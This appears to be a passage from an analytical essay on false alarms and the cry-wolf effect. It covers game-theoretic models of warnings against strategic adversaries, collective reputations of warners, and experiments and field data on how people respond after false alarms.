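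Alizamir and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for some false alarms and omissions by real agencies. Outsiders would find this hard to check because they would need to know what the agency knew when it decided. Still, the result suggests that we shouldn't assume a respected agency has no reason to exaggerate.

### Adversaries who wait

A terrorist who hears that the police are on alert may postpone an attack, whereas a storm will arrive regardless of any warning. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, point out that a warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm to the public, so people respond less to the next one.

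This changes how much a false alarm should damage the warner's credibility. In the earlier example, the informed boy's alarms were right 80% of the time and the indiscriminate boy's 10%, so each false alarm multiplied the odds that a boy was informed by about 0.22. Suppose the danger is instead an attacker who calls off half of his attacks when he hears the alarm. An attack now follows 40% of the informed boy's alarms and 5% of the indiscriminate boy's. Each false alarm multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so it should damage credibility much less. However, the informed boy will have three times as many false alarms, and on average he will need about two and a half times as many warnings to build the same reputation. An audience that doesn't account for the attacks called off will stop trusting a good source far too soon.

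In Bakshi and Pinker's game between a government and a terrorist, the prospect of false alarms leads either to long periods of continuous warning or to more attacks at lower warning levels. This happens even when the government is competent and has no political motive. Bakshi and Pinker recommend separating public warnings from the deployment of security forces. Pinker had noted in *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism* (2007) that warnings are fairly cheap but lose their effect through false alarms, while trained personnel are expensive and can guard only particular places. Deploying guards without a public alert therefore costs money but doesn't try the public's patience.

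An attacker may also delay an attack to discredit the person warning about it. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models an expert who gets a noisy private signal in each period about whether an attack is feasible, such as a security analyst at a bank who warns the manager about a hacker. The analyst is tempted to exaggerate the threat to get more protection, but she also wants the manager to believe her later warnings. If the hacker delays an attack he could have carried out, the manager sees another false alarm.

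The hacker's delays make the manager more tired of warnings, but they can also make the analyst more truthful. Suppose that if the hacker never waited, an attack would follow 60% of her well-founded warnings. If he holds back half the time, an attack follows only 30% of them. Even her best warnings now look false 70% of the time, so she has little credibility to spare for weak ones and a stronger reason to warn only when the evidence is good. Kolb and Conitzer show that both the analyst and the manager can end up better off than if the hacker did not act strategically.

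They also find cases where the analyst's ability to exaggerate benefits both her and the manager, because exaggerated warnings lead to more defense and the hacker delays more. Forbidding all exaggeration could therefore backfire against an intelligent adversary. I would not apply this to floods or earthquakes, which a warning can't delay.

### Audiences that dislike false alarms

The council in the siren example ignores an alarm only when the chance of danger is too low. Real audiences may also comply less often because false alarms annoy them. Roulston and Smith added this effect to the cost-loss model by letting compliance rise with the warning threshold, since a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms.

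In their simplest version, the forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the compliance rate equals the threshold. If protection costs almost nothing, the ordinary cost-loss rule would have the forecaster warn at almost any probability. But hardly anyone would then respond. The formulas give:

| Warning threshold | Alarms that are false | Events with a warning | Compliance | Losses that people avoid |
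|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 5% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. At the time, Britain's weather service, the Met Office, used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high by the cost-loss rule, but Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it.

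Their more general model gives less support to this defense. Raising the threshold helps most when the audience is only moderately intolerant and confident forecasts are common. In one such case, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, a threshold of about 30% cuts the average cost by more than half. But confident forecasts of severe weather are rare, and an audience that would justify a 60% threshold ignores nearly all other warnings. In that case, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%.

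Roulston and Smith assumed the link between threshold and compliance without measuring it. Their argument for publishing probabilities doesn't depend on the exact shape of that link, because a forecaster who issues a warning without a probability has to guess both users' cost-loss ratios and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Bolton and Katok (2018) report in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* that earlier studies found people decide better with probabilities than with a best guess alone, though not as well as they could.

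In the flood simulation by Sawada and colleagues, where public trust depends on the forecaster's record, forecasters did best with a fairly high threshold even when protective action was free. Each false alarm reduced preparation for later floods, which the researchers call an "implicit cost". The best threshold was relatively high when a false alarm reduced trust eight times as much as a miss, and lower when the ratio was reversed. A forecaster therefore needs to know which error reduces public trust more, and assuming that it is the false alarm would be risky.

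### Alerts that prevent a panic

Some alarms can cause the disaster they warn of. If depositors hear that a bank may fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, design an alert for this situation with the highest possible threshold. The regulator promises to wait a short time and then sound the alert only if failure has become inevitable.

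Their simplest example has two depositors and a bank that may be good, bad or in between. A good bank always survives, a bad one always fails, and one in between fails only if somebody withdraws. A depositor who withdraws immediately gets 1. One who never withdraws gets 2 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. One who waits and then withdraws from a failing bank gets slightly less than 1 because of the delay.

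Announcing at the start that the bank isn't bad does not prevent a panic. Each depositor may still fear that the other will withdraw, and then withdrawing is the right response. The promised alert works better because it takes account of early withdrawals as well as the bank's condition. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of being good and the delay costs 0.05. Even if the other depositor withdraws at once, waiting for the alert is worth at least

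0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.055,

which is more than 1. Both depositors therefore wait. Neither has withdrawn, so no alert comes unless the bank was bad from the start, and silence tells them that their money is safe.

The method works only if the wait is short and does little harm, depositors think the bank could be either good or bad, and the regulator can tell when failure is inevitable. Basak and Zhou compare their alert to bank stress tests. American regulators, for example, announced the procedures for one in February 2009 and published the results that May. The rule would be useless for the dam, because a siren that sounds only when the dam is certain to fail leaves people too little time to run.

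### Better detection, costlier alarms or a higher threshold

A warner whose audience has begun to ignore alarms can look for better evidence, make alarms more burdensome to issue, or warn less readily. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) compares the first two in a game between an authority and an employee. The authority gets a signal about whether a building is under threat and decides whether to order an evacuation. The employee, who can't see the signal, decides whether to obey. A needless evacuation harms the authority less than the employee, so the authority may order one even when the signal is reassuring. The game is played only once, so compliance falls because the employee expects false alarms, not because she has experienced any.

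In Rigos and colleagues' example, there is a threat on one occasion in 2,000. It would cost the employee $1.5 million in death, injury or lost property, and leaving removes 99% of that risk. An evacuation costs the authority $100 in lost profit, plus $20 for giving the order, and costs the employee $200. Rigos and colleagues report partial compliance when the signal is right 80% of the time. This appears to be a mistake, because the employee should always obey. Even if the authority ordered an evacuation on every occasion, leaving would save her about $740 on average for a cost of $200.

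The effect does appear if leaving costs her more, say $1,500 because she would miss an important deadline. The model's formulas then give:

| Accuracy of the signal | Orders after a reassuring signal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% of the time | 9% |
| 80% | 28% of the time | 23% |
| 90% | Never | 100% |

Full compliance isn't possible when the signal is 70% or 80% accurate. If the employee always obeyed, the authority would order an evacuation whatever the signal, and she would then prefer to stay. At 90% accuracy, a reassuring signal makes the threat so unlikely that even the authority doesn't want an evacuation, so the employee can trust every order.

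Making orders more expensive can have the same effect. At 80% accuracy, if each order cost the authority about $86 per employee instead of $20, it would stop ordering evacuations after reassuring signals, and compliance would rise from 23% to 100%. Rigos and colleagues call this wasteful compared with better detection, since the authority also pays the extra cost when the threat is real. It might not reduce the number of alarms against an adversary, since in Bakshi and Pinker's game, raising the cost of warnings can make them more frequent. Rigos and colleagues also suggest announcing drills in advance, so that employees don't mistake them for real orders.

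Raising the threshold needs no new equipment and no payment, but it turns some hits into misses. Suppose danger has a base rate of 5% and the audience's loss is five times its cost of protection. Gauge readings follow a bell curve whose average is two standard deviations higher in danger than in safety. With a better gauge the gap is three standard deviations. If everyone complies, the results over 10,000 occasions are:

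| Siren | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Sounds at a 20% chance of danger | 294 | 357 | 206 | about 1,680 |
| Sounds at a 50% chance | 159 | 64 | 341 | about 1,930 |
| Better gauge, sounds at 20% | 418 | 206 | 82 | about 1,030 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 50% removes more than four-fifths of the false alarms, but it also causes more misses, so with full compliance the siren saves 570 units instead of 820. The higher threshold is therefore better only if compliance at the lower one would be less than about 70% of what it would be at the higher one. A forecaster who raises the threshold to protect credibility should have evidence that the extra false alarms would reduce compliance by that much.

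A better gauge reduces both false alarms and misses, so it helps no matter which error the audience resents. Sawada and colleagues likewise advise forecasters to improve accuracy first and then adjust the threshold to public trust. In their simulation, a badly chosen threshold did more harm when forecasts were poor. But the best threshold depended more on which error hurt trust more as forecasts became more accurate.

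## How one warner's false alarms affect other warners

A forecaster with a good gauge and a sensible threshold can still lose credibility because of someone else's false alarms. If one engineer warns that a dam will fail and it doesn't, the council may be slower to believe the next engineer, even though she had no part in the first warning. The council's doubt can be reasonable, since the two engineers may have more in common than their job title. A class of warners has a collective reputation when an audience judges the class as a whole rather than its individual members.

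### How far distrust should spread

Suppose the council gives each of two engineers, A and B, a 50% chance of being reliable. With probability *r*, B is the same type as A, and otherwise B's type has nothing to do with A's. A then raises a false alarm, and the council's trust in A falls to 20%. Its trust in B should now be

*r* × 20% + (1 − *r*) × 50%.

B loses *r* times as much trust as A does, so trust in B falls to 32% if *r* is 0.6 but only to 47% if *r* is 0.1.

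A true alarm from B can also repair A's reputation. Suppose a reliable engineer's alarms come true 80% of the time and an unreliable one's 10%, as with the informed and indiscriminate boys. If *r* is 0.6 and B's next alarm comes true, trust in B rises from 32% to 79%. Trust in A rises from 20% to 41%, even though A has issued no new alarm.

The right value of *r* depends on why A was wrong. If a faulty river gauge misled A, the council should also doubt everyone else who relies on that gauge, whoever employs them. If A's flood model or training was at fault, the council should doubt people who use the same model or learned the same methods. If A exaggerated because a construction firm was paying, the council should doubt other engineers with the same funding or incentives, even if they use different instruments. In that case, it would have almost no extra reason to doubt a salaried inspector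 who uses A's gauge.

Often the council won't know the cause and will have to average *r* over the possibilities. If B shares the gauge but not the paymaster, *r* might be 0.9 if the gauge is to blame and 0.1 if the money is. A council that thinks the two causes equally likely would then use the average, 0.5.

### How newcomers inherit a bad name

This rule treats each warner's type as fixed, but distrust can also change how warners behave. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) showed that a group can stay distrusted long after the members who caused the distrust have left. His main example is corruption, but the model also fits inspectors who might exaggerate the faults they find in dams.

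Each year an inspector meets a new dam owner, who either trusts her and pays for everything she recommends or does only the minimum. Some inspectors never exaggerate, some always do, and opportunists exaggerate if it benefits them. The owner may or may not find out about an inspector's past exaggerations, and can't tell how long she has been working. A clean record might therefore belong to an honest veteran, a newcomer or an exaggerator whom nobody has exposed.

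For example, suppose 40% of inspectors never exaggerate, 10% always do and 50% are opportunists. Each year a tenth of all inspectors leave, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace them. An owner finds out about past exaggeration half the time, and trusts an inspector only if her report is at least 80% likely to be honest. An inspector gains 100 a year from being trusted and 35 a year from exaggerating, and a gain loses 15% of its value for each year she has to wait for it.

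If the opportunists are honest, 94% of inspectors with clean records are honest, so owners trust them. An opportunist who started to exaggerate would gain 233 over her career but lose 283 from the loss of owners' trust, so she stays honest. If the opportunists all exaggerate, only 55% of inspectors with clean records are honest. Owners then trust nobody, and an opportunist has nothing to gain from a clean record, so she keeps exaggerating. The same people can remain in either situation indefinitely.

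Suppose the inspectors start out honest, but for one year a temporary bonus tempts every opportunist to exaggerate. Those opportunists keep exaggerating after the bonus ends because, in this version of the model, an inspector who has exaggerated ten times is no more likely to be found out than one who has done so once. Even if every opportunist who joined later were honest, only 62% of inspectors with clean records would be honest after a year, and the share would not pass 80% until the eighth year.

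An opportunist who joins in the first year would therefore have to stay honest for seven years before anyone trusted her. Because that trust is so far off, it is worth only 107 to her, so she exaggerates. Her exaggeration keeps owners suspicious, and the next newcomers exaggerate too. Owners still trust no inspector after 30 years, even though only 4% of those who were working at the time of the scandal remain.

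A short crackdown may not help. With these numbers, a crackdown would have to make exaggeration unprofitable for at least five years, so that newcomers would have only two more years to wait for trust. Tirole acknowledges that he has an example but no general proof that groups lose a good reputation more easily than they regain it.

The trap depends on owners having some information about individuals, but not too much. If owners rarely found out about past exaggeration, no opportunist would be honest, but if they almost always found out, a clean record would earn trust even in a group with a terrible reputation. In the example, honesty and lasting distrust are both possible if the chance of finding out is between about 41% and 93%.

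Newcomers suffer only because owners can't tell that they are new. If licenses showed the year each inspector started, owners could trust newcomers at once, since 90% of them are either always honest or would be honest if trusted. Where outsiders can't tell members apart at all, the group has to enforce honesty itself. In Tirole's 1993 working paper on the same theory, a firm whose customers see only its average quality dismisses workers it catches doing bad work. Once the firm has a bad reputation, its only chance of recovery may be to dismiss everyone, including the honest workers.

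### When a shared name helps

Sharing a reputation also has advantages. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011) note in *The Economics of Collective Brands* that a shared name gives the audience more information about past quality. A volcano observatory that issues one warning every ten years may never build a record that anyone can judge, but twenty such observatories under one name would issue two warnings a year. The drawback is free riding, since a member that spends less on quality keeps all the savings but suffers only part of the damage to the name.

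Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019) argue in *The benefit of collective reputation* that a shared name can also prevent complacency. They imagine two limousine drivers who work for the same company. Each customer sees recent reviews and pays in advance. Only a competent driver can improve the ride by making an effort. The company chooses whether reviews name the driver.

Suppose half of all drivers are competent, and a competent driver who makes an effort nearly always gets a good review, while no other driver ever does. If reviews identify the driver, one good review proves that he is competent. While customers can still see that review, another adds nothing, so he may stop trying. If reviews don't identify the driver, one good review tells customers only that at least one driver is competent. After a second good review, they think their next driver is about 83% likely to be competent, compared with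 about 50% after a bad one, so a competent driver still has a reason to make an effort.

Over a longer period, free riding weakens this advantage, because Brian's good rides support the company's name even if Adam stops trying. Neeman and colleagues find that when drivers are fairly impatient and only competent ones can get good reviews, a shared name gives them stronger incentives than separate names if customers already think most drivers are competent, but weaker incentives if customers think few are. These results reverse when competent drivers who try never fail, so that a single bad review proves incompetence.

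A lone forecaster who once foresaw a crash could rely on that success for years, while a member of a respected forecasting bureau would have to keep working. A lone warner may stop trying if one false alarm is enough to ruin her credibility, but under a shared name her later work can still repair some of the damage. The model is about effort, though, and a shared name might not make anyone more honest. A large membership may also encourage free riding. Neeman and colleagues cite a claim that Washington apples got worse in the 1990s partly because so many growers shared the name.

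### How far distrust spreads in practice

One company's misconduct can damage a reputation it shares with others. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimated that the scandal reduced the value consumers placed on other German carmakers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and those carmakers' annual sales by 34.6%. They combined a model of demand with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one.

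The effect is large for firms that had no part in Volkswagen's scheme, but it doesn't prove that buyers overreacted, since they had some reason to suspect companies that made similar engines under similar rules. In 2020 Daimler, which makes Mercedes cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American allegations that it had cheated on diesel emissions. Volkswagen also deceived people, so its case is a better guide to what happens after a warner lies than after an honest false alarm.

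Experiments with automatic alarms come closer to the cry-wolf problem. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), participants watched eight gauges for failures, with a separate automated aid for each. Seven aids were always right. The other was right 70% of the time, and its errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others. Both kinds of error made participants depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms reduced their dependence more. Full pooling, in which people judge each aid by the average reliability of the group, can't justify much distrust here because that average was 96%.

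People report the same spread of distrust when they only imagine a failure. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans to picture themselves on a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. The participants then rated their trust in the masks and in four other devices, including the autopilot and the landing gear, from −3 to +3. Another 120 people imagined a rental car, and for some the low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. In both studies, people trusted both the faulty device and the others less. Of the personal characteristics tested, only a dislike of automation failures predicted how far distrust spread.

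Some of this distrust may be reasonable, since an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear, so the passengers' *r* should be above zero. But the participants only gave opinions, and a passenger who distrusts the autopilot can't do much about it, unlike someone deciding whether to obey a siren.

Distrust spreads further when the members of a class look alike. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found, in 13 studies with 3,724 participants, that people generalized more from the failure of an AI system used in government than from a human failure. *r* should be higher for two systems that share data or software than for two that share only the label "AI".

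Richardson's ground squirrels, which call out when they see a predator, can distinguish between reliable and unreliable callers. In an experiment that Milius describes in *When ground squirrels cry badger*, James Hare and Brent Atkins played recordings of one squirrel's alarm calls while wheeling a stuffed badger toward the colony, and played another squirrel's calls with no badger. By the tenth false alarm, the animals no longer became vigilant at the unreliable squirrel's calls. They still responded strongly to the reliable squirrel's calls, even when no badger appeared.

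The squirrels can do this because they can tell who is calling. According to Wilson and Hare (2006), earlier work showed that the calls convey the caller's identity and reliability. One squirrel's nervousness is also little evidence that its neighbors are nervous, so a low *r* suits the colony. But recognizing the source isn't always enough, since the people watching eight gauges could tell the aids apart and still distrusted them all.

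### Judging a warner apart from the class

The record of a warner's class is most useful when she has little record of her own. Suppose 10% of the warnings from some class come true, and the audience gives this the weight of 20 past warnings, which is a Beta(2, 18) prior. If a new member has been right three times out of five, the audience should expect 20% of her warnings to come true. If she has been right 30 times out of 50, it should expect 46%, which is much closer to her own rate of 60%. The class's record deserves less weight when its members are less alike, and if they differ widely, it may deserve the weight of only two or three warnings.

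Pooling, or judging a warner by the record of her class, becomes a mistake once she has a long record of her own. It is also a mistake to group warners by a label that had nothing to do with the false alarm, as can happen with failed prophecies of doom.

A warner can separate herself from other warners by showing that she doesn't share the cause of their mistakes. She can publish her data and methods, say who pays her, and keep a dated record of forecasts under her own name. Disagreeing with them before the outcome is known helps most. Suppose A gives a flood an 80% chance this year, B publicly says 10%, and there is no flood. The odds that B's estimate was better rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If B had only disowned A afterwards, the council would have learned very little, because a charlatan would have done the same.

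An engineer can also distinguish herself from other warners dishonestly, by playing down a danger she believes in, as in Morris's game. The council should therefore check whether she has failed to warn of real dangers before it rewards her for being different.

### Who pays for exaggeration

A warner who exaggerates may get more attention now, but if the event doesn't happen, other warners together lose more trust than she does. Suppose an audience has 50% trust in each of ten warners, with *r* = 0.6 between any two. If one of them exaggerates and trust in her falls to 20%, she loses 30 percentage points. The other nine lose 18 points each, or 162 in total. If she considers only her own reputation, she ignores about five-sixths of the damage. People are more willing to warn once others have done so, but by the time they speak, an exaggerator may have made the audience less willing to listen.

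Groups can limit this damage in ways that individuals can't. *Sustaining Group Reputation* describes two of them, sharing information about members and punishing those who misbehave. For example, an engineers' association could record its members' forecasts, publish their scores and expel members who persistently overstate their confidence, without punishing those whose honest warnings of unlikely dangers come to nothing.

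## What people do after false alarms: experiments and field records

How much one warner's exaggeration harms other warners depends on whether people stop responding after false alarms. Researchers who measure this often separate compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means doing nothing as long as the alarm is silent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, credit this distinction to Meyer. A driver who stops when the oil light comes on is complying with it, and one who never checks the oil because the light is off is relying on it. In Meyer's account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

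Lower compliance isn't always a mistake. Under the cost-loss rule, people whose cost-loss ratio is above 0.3 should ignore an alarm that is true 30% of the time. An experiment can therefore find a cry-wolf effect among people who are behaving sensibly, and judging whether they are requires knowing their payoffs.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In the doctoral thesis *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students work on two tasks while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and varied in urgency. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none. Urgency and the difficulty of the other work changed response rates only modestly. Later researchers usually cite a 1995 paper by Bliss, Gilson and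 Deaton, which found the same pattern.

Unless people can tell which alarms are more likely to be true, matching can't beat the better of the two simple rules, answering every alarm or answering none. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, and count the cost of protecting once as one unit:

| Response | Total cost if the loss is 10 units | Total cost if the loss is 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 100 | 100 |
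| Answer a quarter of them at random | about 213 | about 63 |
| Answer none | 250 | 50 |

Someone who matches probabilities answers alarms at the rate they prove true. This is a mistake, because that rate should only determine whether the alarms are worth answering at all. Such a person ignores far too many alarms when the loss from ignoring a true one is large, and answers too many when it is small.

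### Ignoring alarms and checking them

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarms in four experiments with 256 participants, who ran the simulated control room of a chemical plant. An automatic system checked the quality of each container and showed a red or a green light. Participants had about five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass. The system's hit rate was 80% and its false-alarm rate was 40%. By changing how often containers were bad, the researchers produced alarms with a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

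In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. They practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then learned the system's exact record. In the test, each correct decision earned two points and each wrong one lost two. A needless rework therefore lost as many points as a missed fault, so the best rule was to answer every alarm if more than half of them were true and none if fewer than half were.

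When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 participants answered nearly every alarm, which was correct. When 50% or fewer were true, 16 of 35 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. This is a strong cry-wolf effect, but ignoring alarms was not an error at these payoffs, and it left more time for a second task, ordering chemicals, which also earned points.

Another 16 of the 35 answered some alarms and ignored others. They answered even more than probability matching would predict, and those whose alarms were mostly false paid for it. The next table gives the average response rate of participants with such mixed strategies, and the share of correct decisions it would produce:

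| Precision | Alarms they answered | Correct decisions | Correct under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| 30% | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 64% | 70% |

Manzey and colleagues suggest that these people were reluctant to ignore an alarm. That reluctance might serve them well outside the laboratory. If a missed fault were ten times as bad as a needless rework, every alarm with 30% precision would be worth answering, and the participants who ignored those alarms would be making a mistake.

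False alarms did not reduce reliance in this experiment. In the three groups with the fewest misses, everyone trusted the green light, although the red light was right only 10% to 50% of the time, depending on the group. Participants in the group with the most misses even relied on the green light too much. It was right only 41% of the time, so they should have sent every container back, but only two of the ten did so consistently.

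The second experiment let 80 new participants check a container before deciding. Checking took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Participants checked most alarms even when 90% were false, and nobody in the two groups with the least precise alarms ignored more than nine in ten. Participants decided correctly after 98% of alarms when precision was 10%, but after only 82% when it was 70%, because they trusted the more precise alarms enough to act without checking.

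Checking alarms took time. In the three groups with precision of 50% or less, participants completed about 14 fewer orders per block of 100 containers than their counterparts in the first experiment, a loss of about 21 points. That loss was justified at 50% precision, where checking every alarm was worth about 107 points more than ignoring them all. At 10% precision, checking was worth only about 17 points more, so participants would have done about as well to ignore the alarms. They seem to have disliked misses more than the payoffs justified. Many people accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container when precision was 90%, but people went to great trouble to avoid a 10% risk of passing a bad one when precision was 10%.

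In the third experiment, checking an alarm took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth added another task, and the extra workload did change how people responded. Being able to check alarms may therefore protect people from the cry-wolf effect, but less reliably when they are busy.

### Advice without a probability

Like a check, a stated probability can reduce the uncertainty behind an alarm. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested how much it helps. In the main study, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a cost-loss game, choosing each time whether to pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or take the risk. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of them and 75 for the rest. The chance of a loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. Participants saw only the probability, only advice to pay or take the risk,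 both, or neither. After each round, everyone learned whether the loss had occurred.

When protection cost 75 tokens, participants should have paid only if the chance of a loss was above 75%. Without a forecast, they paid in about 22% of those rounds. Advice to pay raised this to 62%, the probability alone raised it to 88%, and the two together raised it to 82%. Advice worked slightly better than probabilities when it matched what people would have done anyway.

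Refusing good advice 38% of the time was an error, because the instructions said that following the advice would earn the most money on average. If the probabilities were spread evenly, as the paper's benchmarks imply, only about one in eight recommendations to pay would prove unnecessary. But ignoring a recommendation to pay cost an average of only 12.5 tokens, or just over a cent, and people might take more care when they have more at stake.

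Bolton and Katok also found that when a forecast called for a departure from the usual choice, each earlier wrong forecast reduced the odds that participants would follow the new one by about 9% if they saw only advice and by about 5% if they saw the probability. Compliance did not collapse, because it also rose with practice. In a second study, explaining how the advice was calculated was a poor substitute for showing the probability.

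These figures are weaker evidence about crying wolf than the paper's title suggests, because Bolton and Katok count any wrong forecast as a false alarm. When protection cost 75 tokens, most rounds called for taking the risk, and roughly nine in ten of the wrong forecasts would have been misses, meaning losses after advice to take the risk. The study shows that people fall back on their usual choice after a source has been wrong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms.

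In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Salting had a cost, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers gave some groups more false alarms (unnecessary recommendations to salt) than others.

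Decisions were worse when the forecasting aid had a very high false-alarm rate, and also when it had a very low one, because it then missed more freezes. Both kinds of error could make people distrust the aid, which was expensive because the penalty for a freeze was large. A small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference to compliance or to the quality of decisions, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both. An agency that wants to win back its audience may therefore gain more by starting to publish probabilities than by slightly reducing false alarms.

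### Learning too little from a bad record

In both studies, people who lost confidence in the advice tended to do worse, but people can also keep too much confidence in a bad source. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 2,000 British residents stated how much they would pay to protect themselves in each of ten seasons. An extreme season would wipe out an unprotected participant's 500 points, worth £5. Each forecast gave the probability of an extreme season and carried a warning if that probability was 60% or higher.

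The researchers assigned participants to one of three forecasting systems without telling them how accurate it was. In the first nine seasons, false alarms made up 13% of outcomes under the accurate system and 48% under an alarmist one. The third system produced misses in 47% of seasons. In the tenth season all three gave accurate forecasts, so any difference in behavior came from what people had experienced earlier.

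Participants who received a warning in that season offered an average of 330 points if their system had been accurate and 305 if it had been alarmist. The researchers class this cry-wolf effect as small, at 0.2 standard deviations. About 75% of the accurate system's warnings had come true, compared with 42% of the alarmist one's. Someone who went by those records alone and wanted to maximize average earnings would have offered about 370 points in the first case and 210 in the second, a difference of about 160. Nine seasons are a short record, and the stated probabilities gave people some reason to keep trusting the forecasts, but a difference of only 25 points is still hard to justify.

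People were almost as slow to learn from misses. When there was no warning, people whose system had missed many extreme seasons offered 202 points and those with the accurate system offered 170, although the records implied a difference of about 140. Misses also made people respond more strongly to warnings, when they offered an average of 349 points. They may have concluded that extreme seasons were common, which a false alarm would not suggest.

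Mu, Kaplan and Dankers, in *Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings*, found no significant cry-wolf effect among 341 University of Exeter students. The students had 60 chances to move goods into a warehouse before a possible storm. They made the choice with the best average payoff, given what they knew, about 80% of the time, and earned 1,525 tokens per round out of a possible 1,561. However, Mu and colleagues counted a warning as false when moving the goods had the lower average payoff, whether or not the storm came. By that measure, the false alarm rate never rose above 23%, which they think was too low to produce the effect.

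### Treating false alarms and misses alike

Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, tested whether people can weigh false alarms against missed events when choosing between warning systems. They ran sessions in 2021 and 2025 with 207 participants in total, each of whom started with $25. Drawing a black ball cost $20 unless the participant had paid $5 for protection, so the cost-loss ratio was 0.25.

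Before deciding, participants received a hint from one of a group of cartoon gremlins. Some gremlins always told the truth, some always said "black" and some always said "white". The participants knew how many of each there were, so they could work out the rates of false alarms and misses. Because they did not see the outcomes as they went along, the experiment tests how people use a known error rate and can't show how they react to experiencing false alarms.

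| Hint and source | Average chance of a black ball | Share who protected | Share who should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White", no errors | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| "White", false alarms only | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| "White", both errors | 11% | 41% | 8% |
| "Black", no errors | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| "Black", false alarms only | 51% | 81% | 88% |
| "Black", both errors | 54% | 88% | 92% |

The last column assumes that people wanted to maximize their average earnings. By that standard, participants behaved almost as they should have after an alarm from a source that sometimes gave false ones, since the alarm had about a 50% chance of being correct, well above the 25% needed to justify acting on it.

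Participants made a larger mistake when a source that gives false alarms but never misses was silent. A "white" signal from such a source means there is no danger, yet 28% of participants still paid for protection, which no degree of caution justifies. They treated a tendency to false alarms as general unreliability, so they relied less on the source's silence when they should only have complied somewhat less with its alarms. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect, perhaps because the participants who had the most false alarms could also see for themselves that silence was usually safe. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found none either, although their alarmist system was seldom silent and was usually wrong when it was.

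Before receiving a hint, participants also said how much they would pay for it. A hint's value depends on which error the source makes and how common the danger is. Suppose the chance of a black ball is 10% and someone without protection loses $2 on average. If a source catches every black ball but gives a false alarm on half of all safe occasions, buying protection after every warning would cost an average of $2.75, which is more than the $2 loss, so the source is worthless. A source that misses half of the black balls but gives no false alarms reduces the average cost to $1.25, so it is worth 75 cents. If half the balls are black, the first source is worth $1.25 and the second is worthless.

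On average, people paid about the right amount for warnings, but they didn't adjust enough for the kind of error a source made. When black balls were rare (10% or 20%), they paid about 61 cents too much for sources that gave only false alarms. When black balls were more common, they paid about 44 cents too little for such sources, though that figure is less certain. Ugarov and colleagues conclude that most of this pattern fits a rule of thumb in which people treat false alarms and misses alike. If so, buyers of warnings about rare dangers may tolerate too many false alarms, at least until they have to respond to those alarms.

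### Tornado deaths and tornado surveys

Experiments can compare people's behavior with the best response, but participants don't risk death. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), from the UCL Warning Research Centre, states that research has shown a high false-alarm ratio makes warnings less effective at prompting action over time. Studies of real disasters support this claim less consistently than its wording suggests.

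Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analyzed casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

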